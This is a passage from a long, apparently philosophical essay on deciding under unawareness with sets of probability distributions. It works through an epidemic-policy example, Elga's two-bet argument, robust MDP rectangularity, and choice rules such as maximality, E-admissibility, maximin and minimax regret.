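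These assumptions make the calculation much easier. For sets in general, even finding the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. With an s-rectangular set, the planner can find the worst case one situation at a time by dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each situation from the values of those that may follow it. With an sa-rectangular set, the planner only has to find the worst result of each action and pick the action whose worst result is best. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), these two kinds of set are the only ones compatible with dynamic programming in general.

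The drawback is that the agent may guard against combinations that can't occur. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent at a starting point has two actions. One always leads to a good place and the other to a bad place, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The agent gets a reward of 1 in the good place and nothing in the bad place, then returns to the starting point from either. If each period's rewards count for nine tenths as much as those of the period before, an agent who knew the right action would get a total of 4.74. The table shows how much an agent can guarantee itself without knowing the right action.

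| Candidates in the set | Highest guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| The two original candidates | 4.29 |
| Their convex hull | 2.37 |
| Every combination of the two actions' results | 0 |

With the two original candidates, the agent can choose its first action by tossing a coin, see where that action leads, and choose the right action from then on. The convex hull includes a candidate under which both actions lead to the good place half the time, so the agent may learn nothing from the first result. The sa-rectangular set in the last row includes a candidate under which both actions always lead to the bad place, so no policy can guarantee reaching the good place, even though one of the actions is in fact certain to lead there.

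Separating the actions also makes hedging look pointless. In the second case above, A's worst result is 0.2 and B's is 0.1. If the worst cases could occur together, a coin toss would have a worst result of 0.15, so an agent concerned with the worst case would choose A. With the correct pairs, the coin toss guarantees 0.5. More generally, an agent with an sa-rectangular set never needs to randomise, because the worst result of a mixture is the average of the separate worst results.

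Researchers are aware of this drawback. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that sa-rectangular sets are commonly used because the general problem is so hard, but notes that uncertainties about different actions in the same situation are often correlated. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) states that several researchers have proposed weaker assumptions, including s-rectangularity, because sa-rectangular sets lead to excessive caution.

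For an unconsidered proposition, even s-rectangularity may be too strong an assumption. If household size affects both this month's hygiene campaign and next year's vaccination programme, an s-rectangular set allows households to be small for the first decision and large for the second. Keeping each member of the set whole means using the same answer for every decision the proposition affects.

### When the proposition depends on the action

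So far, household size has been the same whichever campaign the policymaker chooses. Troffaes makes a similar assumption, which he calls act-state independence, that the agent's decision doesn't affect the uncertain facts that determine its gain. Grant and colleagues also assume this when they use the same distribution over states for every action.

This assumption can fail. Suppose that, in the first case, campaign A also encourages families to take in elderly relatives. A fully aware policymaker thinks households will be small with probability 0.2 if she runs A and 0.8 if she runs B. Her chances of success are then:

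- with A, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34
- with B, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66

She prefers B, although A is better by 0.1 whether households are small or large. The two members are misleading here because each compares the campaigns with household size held fixed, which leaves out the fact that choosing A makes large households more likely.

The belief set can represent this if we replace the one unconsidered proposition with two: that households would be small if she ran A, and that they would be small if she ran B. Her choice doesn't affect whether either is true. Each can be true or false, which gives four combinations, so the set has four members.

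| Households would be small | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Under both campaigns | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Only under A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only under B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Under neither | 0.2 | 0.1 |

These are all the pairs that we can form from the separate sets, so listing each action's results separately loses no information. Separate sets are therefore appropriate if the proposition's results under different actions can occur in any combination. Allowing every combination also makes the belief set larger, since one proposition can have up to 2^*m* combinations of answers across *m* actions.

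Usually something does restrict them. If A can make households larger but never smaller, and B has no effect on them, then households can't be small only under A. Of the remaining three members, A is better by 0.1 under two and B is better by 0.6 under the other. The fully aware policymaker's figures correspond to probabilities of 0.2 for "both", 0.6 for "only under B" and 0.2 for "neither". If instead B made households larger and A had no effect, "only under B" would be impossible, and A would be better under all three remaining members. So the observer needs to know which action affects the proposition, and in which direction, to build the right set.

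An action can also be evidence about a proposition without affecting it. Perhaps governments tend to choose A in countries where households are already large. Choosing A would then be a sign of large households, but it wouldn't make any household larger. If the policymaker considers only the effects of her choice, the original two members are enough.

The general definition of an action-conditioned distribution allows a proposition's probability to depend on the action. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, uses distributions that are conditional on the agent's strategy. His worked example concerns AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm even if they are hostile. It includes a catch-all, the hypothesis that something happens which none of his explicit hypotheses covers. He guesses that working on AI control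 could change the catch-all's probability by anything from −0.021 to +0.026.

DiGiovanni keeps the two actions together by comparing this work with doing nothing under the same values for each hypothesis. But he also pairs every distribution over the hypotheses with every list of values for them. This requires the two to be independent, which he describes as a simplifying assumption. If the same unconsidered facts affect both how likely a hypothesis is and how good it would be, some of these pairs could not occur however the facts turned out. Two strategies could then seem incomparable only because of an impossible pair.

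## Why not simply give the unconsidered proposition a probability?

If the policymaker had a probability *w* for small households, she could use it to average the two members of her belief set into a single distribution. The campaign would have an expected value of 7/11 × *w* + 9/26 × (1 − *w*), and the quarantine would still be worth 2/5, so she would prefer the campaign whenever *w* was above about 0.19. She could rank every pair of options by expected value, and the conflict between principles that Afonso derives for sets would not arise, but she would need some basis for choosing *w*.

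### Betting on something one cannot name

A common way to measure someone's probability for a proposition is to see which bets on it they accept. Grant and colleagues allow an agent to bet only on propositions it can express. The policymaker can bet on compliance and on the campaign's success, but she can't bet on what she has overlooked, just as Pierre can't bet on the airport, so none of her choices can reveal a value of *w*.

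However, she can have a single probability for the campaign's success without having one for household size. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the campaign succeeds, and she would buy it for anything under 48 cents and sell it for anything above. She then bets almost exactly as if *w* were 11/24, although she has never thought of household size. The unaware agents in Li's and Cozic's models have single probabilities for everything they have considered. So even though she can't name household size, we still need to know whether her evidence supports one probability of success between 0.35 and 0.64 over the others.

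### Equal weights

One option is the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities equally when nothing favours any of them. If the set has two members, each gets a weight of 1/2, and the campaign is worth about 0.49.

The weights depend on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose someone distinguishes large households that contain three generations from those that contain several siblings' families, and the campaign has almost the same chance of success in both. The set now has three members, two of them nearly identical, and the share of the weight given to large households rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Further distinctions of this kind eventually reverse the policymaker's choice.

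| Near-copies of "large households" | Total share of large households | Expected value of campaign | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.49 | Campaign |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.44 | Campaign |
| 5 | 5/6 | 0.39 | Quarantine |

She has learned nothing about her country between the first row and the last. Adding a near-copy hardly changes the range of the belief set.

The same problem affects quantities. Suppose the policymaker knows only that the average household has between two and four people. If she spreads her probability evenly over that range, the chance that the average is below three is 1/2. But she could equally describe the country by its number of households per person, which is between 1/4 and 1/2. An average below three people means more than 1/3 of a household per person, which has a chance of 2/3 if she spreads her probability evenly over this second range.

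In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler uses the general form of this problem to argue that a single distribution can't represent suspended judgement about a quantity. Someone with no opinion about *X* has no opinion about 1/*X* either, and should be no more confident that either quantity lies in one interval than in another of the same length. No single distribution can be uniform over both *X* and 1/*X*. A set containing every distribution over the range doesn't have to favour either description.

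Defenders of equal weights can reply that some divisions are better than others, and that we should merge five near-copies of a possibility into one before assigning weights. This works when we know what the copies have in common, but an agent unaware of household size can't tell which of its possibilities differ only in detail. It is also hard to see why people per household should be a more natural quantity than households per person.

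Equal weights seem right in some cases. Elga (2010) points out in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that we have very little evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet we should clearly be close to 50% confident that it was. He contrasts this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing about the situation suggests a probability that the next object will be toothpaste, but Elga thinks a perfectly rational agent would still have an exact one. He quotes the philosopher James Joyce for the opposing view that the right response to symmetrically incomplete evidence is to have no precise probability, rather than a symmetrical one.

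### Trials that disagree

The policymaker has some evidence from the trials in other countries, where the campaign's success rate given high compliance was 1 in one country and 1/2 in another. Grant and colleagues consider three ways she could respond.

- *Average the trials.* The probability of success given high compliance is then 3/4. Grant and colleagues object that her country belongs to some particular class with its own success rate, so the average is certain to be wrong, and she can't tell by how much or in which direction.
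- *Weight the trials by guesswork.* She could assign each country a probability of being the one most like hers in whatever respects matter. With 0.8 on the country where the campaign always succeeded, she gets 0.9. A colleague who puts 0.2 on it gets 0.6. The success rates are objectively defensible but the weights are guesses, so she can't justify her answer to the public or to the colleague.
- *Keep the interval.* She says only that the probability is between 1/2 and 1.

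They favour the interval because it uses the success rates without adding a guess about which country is most like hers. They trace the idea to the economist Frank Knight, who thought probability judgements apply to large populations but not to individual cases.

Their objection to averaging is weaker than it looks. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, its chance of landing heads is not 1/2, but someone who doesn't know which it has may reasonably give even odds. Likewise, 3/4 can be wrong as a success rate for her country and yet be a sensible degree of belief. The better objection is that averaging is a special case of guessing the weights, with an equal weight for each trial. If researchers ran another trial in a country like the first, the average would rise from 3/4 to 5/6. That increase makes sense if the trial countries are a representative sample of countries like hers, but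 not if researchers chose them for convenience.

The objection to guesswork also matters less when the guesses lead to the same decision. A colleague who puts *w* at 0.2 and one who puts it at 0.8 disagree a lot about the campaign's chances, but both prefer it to the quarantine. If nobody can defend a value below 0.19, the policymaker can justify the campaign to all of them without settling on a value for *w*.

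### Is unawareness just more uncertainty?

Some philosophers think unawareness needs no special treatment. According to DiGiovanni (2026), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill hold in *Cluelessness* that unawareness challenges precise expected values no more than ordinary uncertainty does. They reason that in both cases we lack information about what our actions will lead to, but can still make trade-offs between the possibilities.

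DiGiovanni replies that we can say precisely which outcomes we are trading off under ordinary uncertainty, but not under unawareness. He is writing about impartial altruists, who care about the consequences of their actions for everyone, however distant. Their values apply to very detailed outcomes, so he thinks they have no well-defined expected value for an outcome they can describe only roughly.

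This reply doesn't help much in the epidemic example. The policymaker can describe all three outcomes and has a value for each, so she is missing only a probability. Greaves and MacAskill seem to be right that the difficulty here is familiar, though people disagree about whether even ordinary uncertainty always calls for a single probability.

DiGiovanni also considers a suggestion he attributes to Greaves and Nate Soares, that people reject precise values because they feel uncomfortable committing to a number. He replies that he objects because the number would be arbitrary, not because it is hard to produce. Others argue that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions in practice. He thinks this begs the question, because we would need precise expected values, or a precise distribution, to say which decisions are better. His reply seems fair for a single decision whose results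 nobody will be able to add up, but it is less convincing for a health ministry that faces many outbreaks and can count how many were contained under each method.

### The complete class theorem

A different argument for weights comes from a theorem in statistics. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every undominated way of deciding has the best weighted average result for some set of weights on the cases. Here the cases are the two members of the belief set.

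Suppose the options are campaigns A and B from the case where household size affects them in opposite ways, option C, and a new option D. D's chance of success, like C's, does not depend on household size.

| | Small households | Large households |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Campaign B | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Option C | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Option D | 0.55 | 0.55 |

We can plot each option as a point, with its chance of success in small households on the horizontal axis and in large households on the vertical axis. If the policymaker can also choose at random between options, she can reach every point between them, so the points she can reach form a convex shape. An undominated option lies on the upper right edge of this shape, and we can draw a straight line through that option with the rest of the shape on one side. The slope of the line gives a *w* for which no other option has a higher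 weighted average.

The theorem needs random choices. If D weren't available, neither A nor B would dominate C, but no *w* would recommend C, because A or B always has a weighted average of at least 0.5. A coin toss between A and B is better than C under both members, as before, so it dominates C once we count it as an option. With a finite number of options and all their mixtures, the theorem needs no further conditions.

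The theorem doesn't determine which weights the policymaker should hold. A is best if *w* is above 1/2, D is best if it is between about 0.36 and 1/2, and B is best if it is lower. All three are undominated. She could pick A for a reason unrelated to household size, such as liking its slogan. We could then infer that she acted as if *w* were at least 1/2, but we would learn nothing from this about how likely small households are. She could also pick D because it has the best worst case, without using any weights.

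The theorem does restrict a series of decisions, if we count the whole series as one option. Suppose she chooses A in this outbreak and B in the next, while household size stays the same. Her expected number of successes is 1.0 whether households are small or large. Choosing D both times would give 1.1, so her series is dominated even though each choice in it is undominated. An agent that used the same *w* both times would not make this mistake.

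### Elga's two bets

Elga bases his argument for single probabilities on a case in which someone offers an agent two bets on a proposition *H*, one immediately after the other.

| | If *H* is true | If *H* is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Lose 10 dollars | Win 15 dollars |
| Second bet | Win 15 dollars | Lose 10 dollars |
| Both bets | Win 5 dollars | Win 5 dollars |

The agent cares only about money, knows in advance that both offers are coming, and won't change its opinion of *H* in between. If it assigns *H* a single probability *p*, the first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.6. The second has an expected value of 25*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* is above 0.4. Every *p* meets at least one of these conditions, so the agent never refuses both bets.

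Elga's imprecise agent has a probability for *H* that runs from 10% to 80%, but the policymaker's narrower range is enough to cause the same problem. Suppose she has decided to run the campaign, and *H* is the proposition that it will succeed. The first bet has an expected value of −0.91 dollars if households are small and 6.35 if they are large. For the second bet, the values are 5.91 and −1.35. Each bet has a negative expected value under one member of her set, so a rule that permits whatever is best under some member lets her refuse both and get nothing, even though accepting both would give her 5 dollars for certain.

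Elga finds this absurd and argues that no acceptable rule for imprecise agents prevents it. One candidate is to use the midpoint of the range. If an agent's range for *H* is 10% to 80%, a ticket that pays 100 dollars if *H* is true would then be worth exactly 45 dollars to the agent. Elga objects that evidence too thin to support an exact probability is also too thin to support an exact price.

With two members in the set, the midpoint rule is the same as equal weights. With more members, near-copies don't affect the midpoint, because it depends only on the ends of the range. However, the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1. If the balls in an urn are all red, all black or all white, each colour has a range from 0 to 1 and a midpoint of 1/2, so the midpoints total 3/2. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts the philosopher Sarah Moss's point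 that an agent using this rule may bet in ways that no rational agent with precise probabilities would.

Another proposal lets the agent's choices narrow its beliefs. After refusing the first bet, the agent would keep only the probabilities from 60% to 80%, which favour refusing, and would then accept the second. Elga objects that, under this proposal, an agent who put on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain, although its choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

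#### Accepting the result, or choosing a whole plan

Some defenders of imprecise probabilities accept that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Elga reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi saw no obligation to use the same distribution for both decisions. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it. Chandler thinks implausibility alone isn't enough to reject a whole theory of belief. He adds that the usual ban on dominated options doesn't apply, because the agent never gets to choose directly between taking both bets and taking neither.

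We could instead let the agent choose between whole plans at the start, which would give it four options: both bets, only the first, only the second, or neither. Taking both is 5 dollars better than taking neither under every distribution in the set, so even a permissive rule excludes taking neither. The agent may still plan to take only the second bet, but then it has to follow the plan.

Elga objects to this last step with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has very imprecise beliefs about rain. In one situation, she has refused the first bet and is now offered the second. In another, she is offered only the second. Accepting or refusing it has the same consequences in both situations, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept in one and allow her to refuse in the other. He sees no reason for a rule against breaking plans if breaking one costs her no money.

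This objection assumes that only future consequences should matter to Sally. A commenter on *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Grilo, 2026), a forum post that recommends Elga's paper, asked why it couldn't also matter to her that refusing would complete a dominated series. Her past choices do seem relevant to whether she is acting consistently. But an agent with a single probability avoids the bad series without considering its past choices, so needing a plan is a disadvantage of having a set. The disadvantage disappears if the agent can accept both bets at the start.

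#### Looking ahead

An agent can also avoid refusing both bets by predicting its own later choice. Suppose the policymaker uses maximin expected value, picking the option whose lowest expected value across the members is highest. If she has taken the first bet, she will take the second, because adding it gives her 5 dollars for certain, while refusing it leaves her with a lowest expected value of −0.91. If she has refused the first, she will refuse the second too, because its lowest expected value is −1.35. She can work this out in advance, so her first decision is between 5 dollars and nothing, and she takes the first bet.

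Mahtani goes through the same steps for a range of 0.1 to 0.8 in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016). Chandler proves that the method works for any range if the agent is certain about its own future beliefs and rationality. Elga concedes that his argument doesn't apply to maximin, but points out that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

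The method depends on a rule that settles the later choice. Chandler shows this with a set of two members, one certain that *H* is true and one certain that it is false. A permissive rule allows the agent to accept or refuse the second bet whatever it did before, so the agent may think accepting and refusing equally likely. Under the member that is certain of *H*, the expected value is then −2.5 dollars for taking the first bet and 7.5 dollars for refusing it. The rule therefore permits the agent to refuse the first bet and then the second. Chandler's own calculation uses the other member, which favours taking the first bet, but the conclusion still holds. Mahtani further argues that agents with imprecise probabilities will bet in unstable ways, which undermines any reply that relies on their predicting their own choices.

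The same commenter on Grilo's post suggests a way to look ahead without an exact prediction. The agent should take the first bet, because doing so guarantees that it won't refuse both, while refusing the first leaves some chance that it will. Grilo objects that imprecise probabilities were supposed to permit either choice, and the commenter answers that they do when the first bet is the only one on offer.

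#### The price of consistency

*A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) examines three other rules that keep an agent from refusing both bets. Moss has the agent identify with one member of the set and usually stay with it. Susanna Rinard holds that an action is definitely impermissible if it is impermissible under every member, and she applies this to pairs of actions too. Rohan Sud has the agent avoid any first step that could lead to a series of actions that isn't best under any member.

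Bradley tests the three rules on an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent makes two choices, each about a separate draw, and the first marble is put back before the second draw. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know the chance of red is 1/3. They would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", because they know the chance of "not red" is 2/3. But any distribution that makes red more likely than blue also makes "not blue" more likely than "not red". No distribution in the set strictly favours both choices, so none of the rules can justify these preferences. Yet they are one of the main reasons for using sets of distributions. A defender of sets can give up that reason or look for another rule. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, maintain that Elga's assumptions are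 too strong and that rational choice with imprecise probabilities is possible.

Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't give the policymaker a value for *w*. He says that the same evidence may permit several precise probability functions. Two policymakers with the same evidence could therefore both be rational, one setting *w* at 0.1 and imposing the quarantine, the other setting it at 0.9 and running the campaign. Grilo cites Elga's conclusion as a reason not to worry about DiGiovanni's argument that impartial altruists have no grounds for preferring any action to another. But DiGiovanni objects that any precise value would be arbitrary, and requiring people to pick one doesn't make their choice less arbitrary.

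### Do unknown considerations cancel out?

If we can't find weights for particular unconsidered propositions, we might still be able to ignore them all. DiGiovanni attributes to MacAskill and Soares the argument that we don't know whether the consequences we are unaware of are good or bad on balance, so we should treat them as cancelling out in expectation. But they cancel out only if the possible gains and losses balance in size as well as in probability. In the epidemic example, the campaign is better than the quarantine by 0.24 if households are small and worse by 0.05 if they are large, so equal weights leave it ahead by 0.09.

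DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the unknown consequences doesn't make them precisely symmetrical. One reason is that discovering a new consideration should change our beliefs about those we haven't discovered, which breaks the symmetry.

Suppose an action has ten unconsidered effects, each of which would make it better or worse by 1. Before discovering any of them, we think each is as likely to be good as bad, so their expected total is zero. Then we discover one, and it is bad. What we should now expect from the other nine depends on how we think the effects are related:

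- Perhaps they share a common tendency, and each has either a 3/4 or a 1/4 chance of being bad, with both tendencies equally likely at first. After one bad discovery, each remaining effect has a 5/8 chance of being bad, and the expected total of the nine is −2.25.
- Perhaps there are exactly five good effects and five bad ones. Five good and four bad then remain, for a total of +1.

The symmetry argument gives the right answer before the first discovery in both cases. A defender could add that we shouldn't abandon it now just because a later discovery might break the symmetry, since a good discovery and a bad one would move our expectations by the same amount in opposite directions. That is correct for an agent that has discovered nothing. But people who think about the consequences of their actions have usually made many discoveries already, and which way these should move their expectations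 depends on how the undiscovered effects are related to the known ones. If they have no grounds for choosing between the two models, they can't say whether the remaining effects are good or bad on balance, and zero is no better supported than −2.25 or +1.

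## Which action should an agent with such a set choose?

An agent with a single distribution can pick the action with the highest expected value. With a belief set, each action has an expected value under each distribution in the set, so the agent needs a rule for cases in which the distributions rank the actions differently, as they do for the campaign and the quarantine.

### Six rules and one problem

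To compare the rules, suppose the policymaker has four new options, unrelated to the earlier ones with the same letters. A is certain to contain the disease if households are small and certain to fail if they are large. B is the reverse. C has a 0.6 chance of success and D a 0.4 chance, whatever the household size. Success is worth 1 and failure 0.

| | Small households | Large households |
|---|---|---|
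| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the definitions below, EV(*a*, π) is the expected value of action *a* under member π.

- *Maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in 1991, permits *a* unless there is some other action *b* with EV(*b*, π) > EV(*a*, π) for every π. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* suggests that the idea goes back to the economist Amartya Sen in 1970.
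- *E-admissibility*, which Isaac Levi formulated in the 1970s, permits *a* if there is at least one π for which EV(*a*, π) ≥ EV(*b*, π) for every available *b*.
- *Maximin expected value*, for which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989, picks the action with the highest minimum of EV(*a*, π) across the members.
- *Minimax regret* adapts an idea of Savage's. The regret of *a* under π is the highest expected value available under π minus EV(*a*, π). The rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.
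- *Hurwicz's rule*, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, picks the action with the highest value of α × (its best expected value) + (1 − α) × (its worst). The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's optimism.
- *Equal weights* picks the action with the highest average expected value across the members.

All six rules reject an option if another has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If the set contains only one distribution, they all pick the option with the highest expected value.

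Suppose the policymaker can choose A, B or C. Maximality permits all three because none of them beats another under both members. E-admissibility permits A and B, which are each best under one member, but excludes C, which is second best under both. If we use the convex hull, E-admissibility also permits C. With a weight of *w* on small households, A is worth *w*, B is worth 1 − *w* and C is worth 0.6, so C is best when *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6.

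Maximin picks C because its worst value is 0.6, while A and B each have a worst value of 0. Minimax regret also picks C, which is never more than 0.4 below the best option, while A and B can each be 1 below it. Weighting the distributions equally also favours C, since A and B each average 0.5.

If D replaces C, maximality still permits all three options. But at every *w*, at least one of A and B is now worth at least 0.5, so no weighting makes D best, and E-admissibility excludes D with or without the convex hull. Maximin and minimax regret still select D. The last column of the table shows the results when the policymaker can also choose at random among A, B and D.

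| Rule | From A, B and C | From A, B and D | From A, B, D and their mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, B and every mixture of the two |
| E-admissibility, original members | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| E-admissibility, convex hull | A, B, C | A, B | A, B and every mixture of the two |
| Maximin expected value | C | D | Even mixture of A and B |
| Minimax regret | C | D | Even mixture of A and B |
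| Hurwicz, α = 0.3 | C | D | Even mixture of A and B |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.7 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Equal weights | C | A, B | A, B and every mixture of the two |

Hurwicz's α isn't a probability, although it looks like one. With α = 0.7, A and B are both worth 0.7, but the 0.7 weight goes to small households when valuing A and to large households when valuing B. No single *w* could give both results. The two rules agree when α is 1/2 and the set has two members, because the average of an option's best and worst values is then its average across the members.

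The rules also give different answers in the original epidemic example, where the campaign is worth 7/11 under one member of the set and 9/26 under the other, and the quarantine is worth 2/5 under both. Maximality and E-admissibility permit either action. Maximin picks the quarantine, because 2/5 is more than 9/26. Minimax regret picks the campaign, because the campaign is at most about 0.05 worse than the quarantine, while the quarantine can be 0.24 worse. Equal weights also pick the campaign, as does Hurwicz's rule if α is above about 0.19.

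### Comparing options in pairs or all together

The choice between A, B and D comes from *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003), which uses it to show how maximality, E-admissibility and maximin differ. Maximality compares options two at a time. It permits an option that does at least as well as each rival under some distribution, and the distribution can differ for each rival (*Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, 2018). D beats A if households are large and beats B if they are small, so maximality permits D. E-admissibility rules D out because there is no single distribution under which D does at least as well as both A and B.

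The same thing happens in Troffaes's example, where a coin's probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. One of the six options is a sure payment of 2.35. Maximality permits it along with three others. E-admissibility permits only those three, because at every probability in the range at least one of them has an expected value above 2.35. Maximin permits only the sure payment.

Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, prefers maximality to E-admissibility. One of his conditions for a reasonable rule is union consistency, which requires that an option permitted on each of two menus also be permitted on the combined menu. E-admissibility violates this condition because it permits D when the only alternative is A and when the only alternative is B, but not when both are available. Maximality always satisfies it, because if no rival on either menu beats an option, no rival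 on the combined menu does.

Minimax regret violates a different condition on Bradley's list, contraction consistency, which requires an option picked from a large menu to remain acceptable when some of the others are removed. From A, B and D, minimax regret picks D. Removing B lowers the best available value if households are large from 1 to 0.4. A's largest regret then falls from 1 to 0.4 while D's stays at 0.6, so the rule picks A. The policymaker would therefore switch from D to A on hearing that B, which she wasn't going to choose, is no longer available.

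*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives one set of conditions that only E-admissibility satisfies and another that only maximality satisfies. Anyone who defends either rule by appealing to its conditions still has to argue that they are more reasonable than the other rule's.

### When the agent can toss a coin

Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B succeeds with probability 0.5 under both distributions in the set, which is 0.1 higher than D's probability of success whatever the household size. If the policymaker can randomize this way, maximality no longer permits D.

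Walley proved more generally that if the agent can choose any mixture of its options, and its set of distributions is convex and closed, then maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options. Schervish and colleagues show that this result can fail if the set isn't closed, using a set that lacks part of its boundary and an option that only maximality permits. This exception doesn't arise for a belief set with finitely many members, since its convex hull is always closed. The result can also fail if the set isn't convex. In the last column of the table, the two rules agree for the hull but not for the two original members alone, because a mixture of A and B is never best when *w* is exactly 0 or 1.

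Maximality can permit an option that does worse under every distribution than a random choice between other options, which Troffaes regards as a weakness. In his example, choosing one bet with probability 20% and another with probability 80% has an expected value of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so he thinks we should perhaps not consider the sure 2.35 optimal. E-admissible options don't have this problem, because an option that does at least as well as every other option under some distribution also does at least as well as any random choice between them under that distribution.

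Bradley replies that a mixture the agent can't choose shouldn't count against an option it can choose. This is right in principle, but anyone who can choose either A or B can usually choose a mixture of them by tossing a coin. The policymaker might be an exception if the law requires her to give reasons for her choice. She also has to act on the result of the toss, which is a problem if she uses maximin, because she would choose the mixture over D beforehand but would prefer D to A once the coin had selected A.

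### The convex hull or the original members

Adding averages of its members to the belief set doesn't change which actions are maximal, because an action that is better than another under every member is also better under every average of them. Maximality therefore depends only on the extreme members, those that aren't averages of other members.

Maximin and Hurwicz's rule also depend only on extreme members, because an option's expected value under an average lies between its values under the members averaged. Minimax regret does too, because the best value available under an average is never higher than the average of the best values. Equal weights depend on how many members are in the list, so near-copies affect them. Of the six rules, only E-admissibility requires us to decide whether the averages that fill in the convex hull belong in the set.

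Levi thought that averages of a set's members also belong in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a difficulty for this view. Suppose two towns will each comply with probability 1/3 under one member and 2/3 under the other, and the towns are independent under both. The even average gives each town a probability of 1/2, but it gives both complying a probability of 5/18 (the average of 1/9 and 4/9), rather than the 1/4 that independence requires. Under the average, one town's compliance is therefore evidence that the other will comply, which it isn't under either member.

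This is a good objection if each distribution in the set is supposed to describe a way the world could be. If the whole country has either small households or large ones, there is no third possibility for the averages to represent. But we can also read an average as the beliefs of a fully aware agent that gives small households probability *w*. Such an agent *should* treat one town's compliance as evidence about the other's, because compliance in either town is evidence about household size.

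On this reading, applying E-admissibility to the hull permits an action if some fully aware agent with the same conditional beliefs would choose it. This permits C but not D. Applied to only the original members, E-admissibility permits an action only if it would be best for someone who had learned the household size. That seems too strict because it excludes C for the policymaker, who hasn't learned the household size and may have good reason to hedge.

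### Does maximality waste information?

DiGiovanni uses maximality in his argument about impartial altruists. In 2026, contributors to the EA Forum's critique week objected that the rule discards information the set was meant to hold. Suppose an agent's probability for some proposition ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Most of this range is above 0.5, which seems to favor betting on the proposition at even odds. Maximality permits betting either way, as it would if the range were 0 to 1.

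*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), an entry in the competition, describes this as a veto. Its author imagines an action whose expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from just below zero to a million. Under maximality, the action is not preferred, however high the upper end is. If a little more evidence then raises the lower end to just above zero, maximality requires the action. The author finds it implausible that such weak evidence should matter so much when all the earlier evidence in the action's favour made no difference.

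The same effect appears if we add an option F, worth 0.39 if households are small and 1 if they are large. F is worse than D by 0.01 under one member and better by 0.6 under the other, so maximality treats the two as incomparable, even though F is better under every average that gives small households a weight below about 0.98. If F's lower value were 0.41, maximality would rule out D.

Bradley also grants that a rule of this kind may be too permissive. His example uses a coin of unknown bias. One bet wins a pound if the next toss lands heads, and another wins slightly more, say £1.01, if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet is then better only if the coin lands heads more than 99.8% of the time. If the coin is fair, the first bet is worth 50 pence and the second about a tenth of a penny. Maximality and E-admissibility both still permit the second bet if the agent can't rule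 out a coin that always lands heads.

#### The reply that the members have no weights

A commenter on *Defusing cluelessness* gives what seems to be the best reply. We use a set because our information doesn't determine a single distribution. Each member is one acceptable way of completing that information, and nothing in this construction makes any member an outlier or more credible than another, so the number of members that favour an action has no significance. If two members disagree about which of two actions is better, our information doesn't settle the question, and maximality ranks neither action above the other.

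The author answers that if we can separate plausible distributions from implausible ones, we can probably make finer distinctions. The boundary of the set is often vague, so a member near the edge may be included only because we drew the line arbitrarily. It seems wrong for such a member to be enough to rule out an action. The commenter replies that a function belongs in the set unless some other available function is more plausible, and that this test doesn't rank the remaining members by how plausible they are.

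The commenter's reply works especially well for sets that represent unawareness. A distribution belongs in the policymaker's set because it corresponds to a possible answer about household size, not because it is plausible enough. To give one distribution less weight, she would need a probability for that answer. The claim that F is better than D across 98% of the hull depends on measuring the hull in terms of *w*, and the earlier objections to spreading probability evenly over a quantity also apply to this measure.

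But the veto is also more troubling in one way, because the set doesn't depend on how likely small households are. The policymaker has no preference between F and D even if a fully aware agent would give small households a one-in-a-million chance and choose F without hesitation. Building the set, not applying maximality, discarded the information that would justify preferring F. In a similar discussion, *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant would weight the two ends of a 10% to 40% forecast equally, arriving at 25%. The reply was that this is a criticism of imprecise probabilities themselves rather than of maximality.

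#### The midpoint rule

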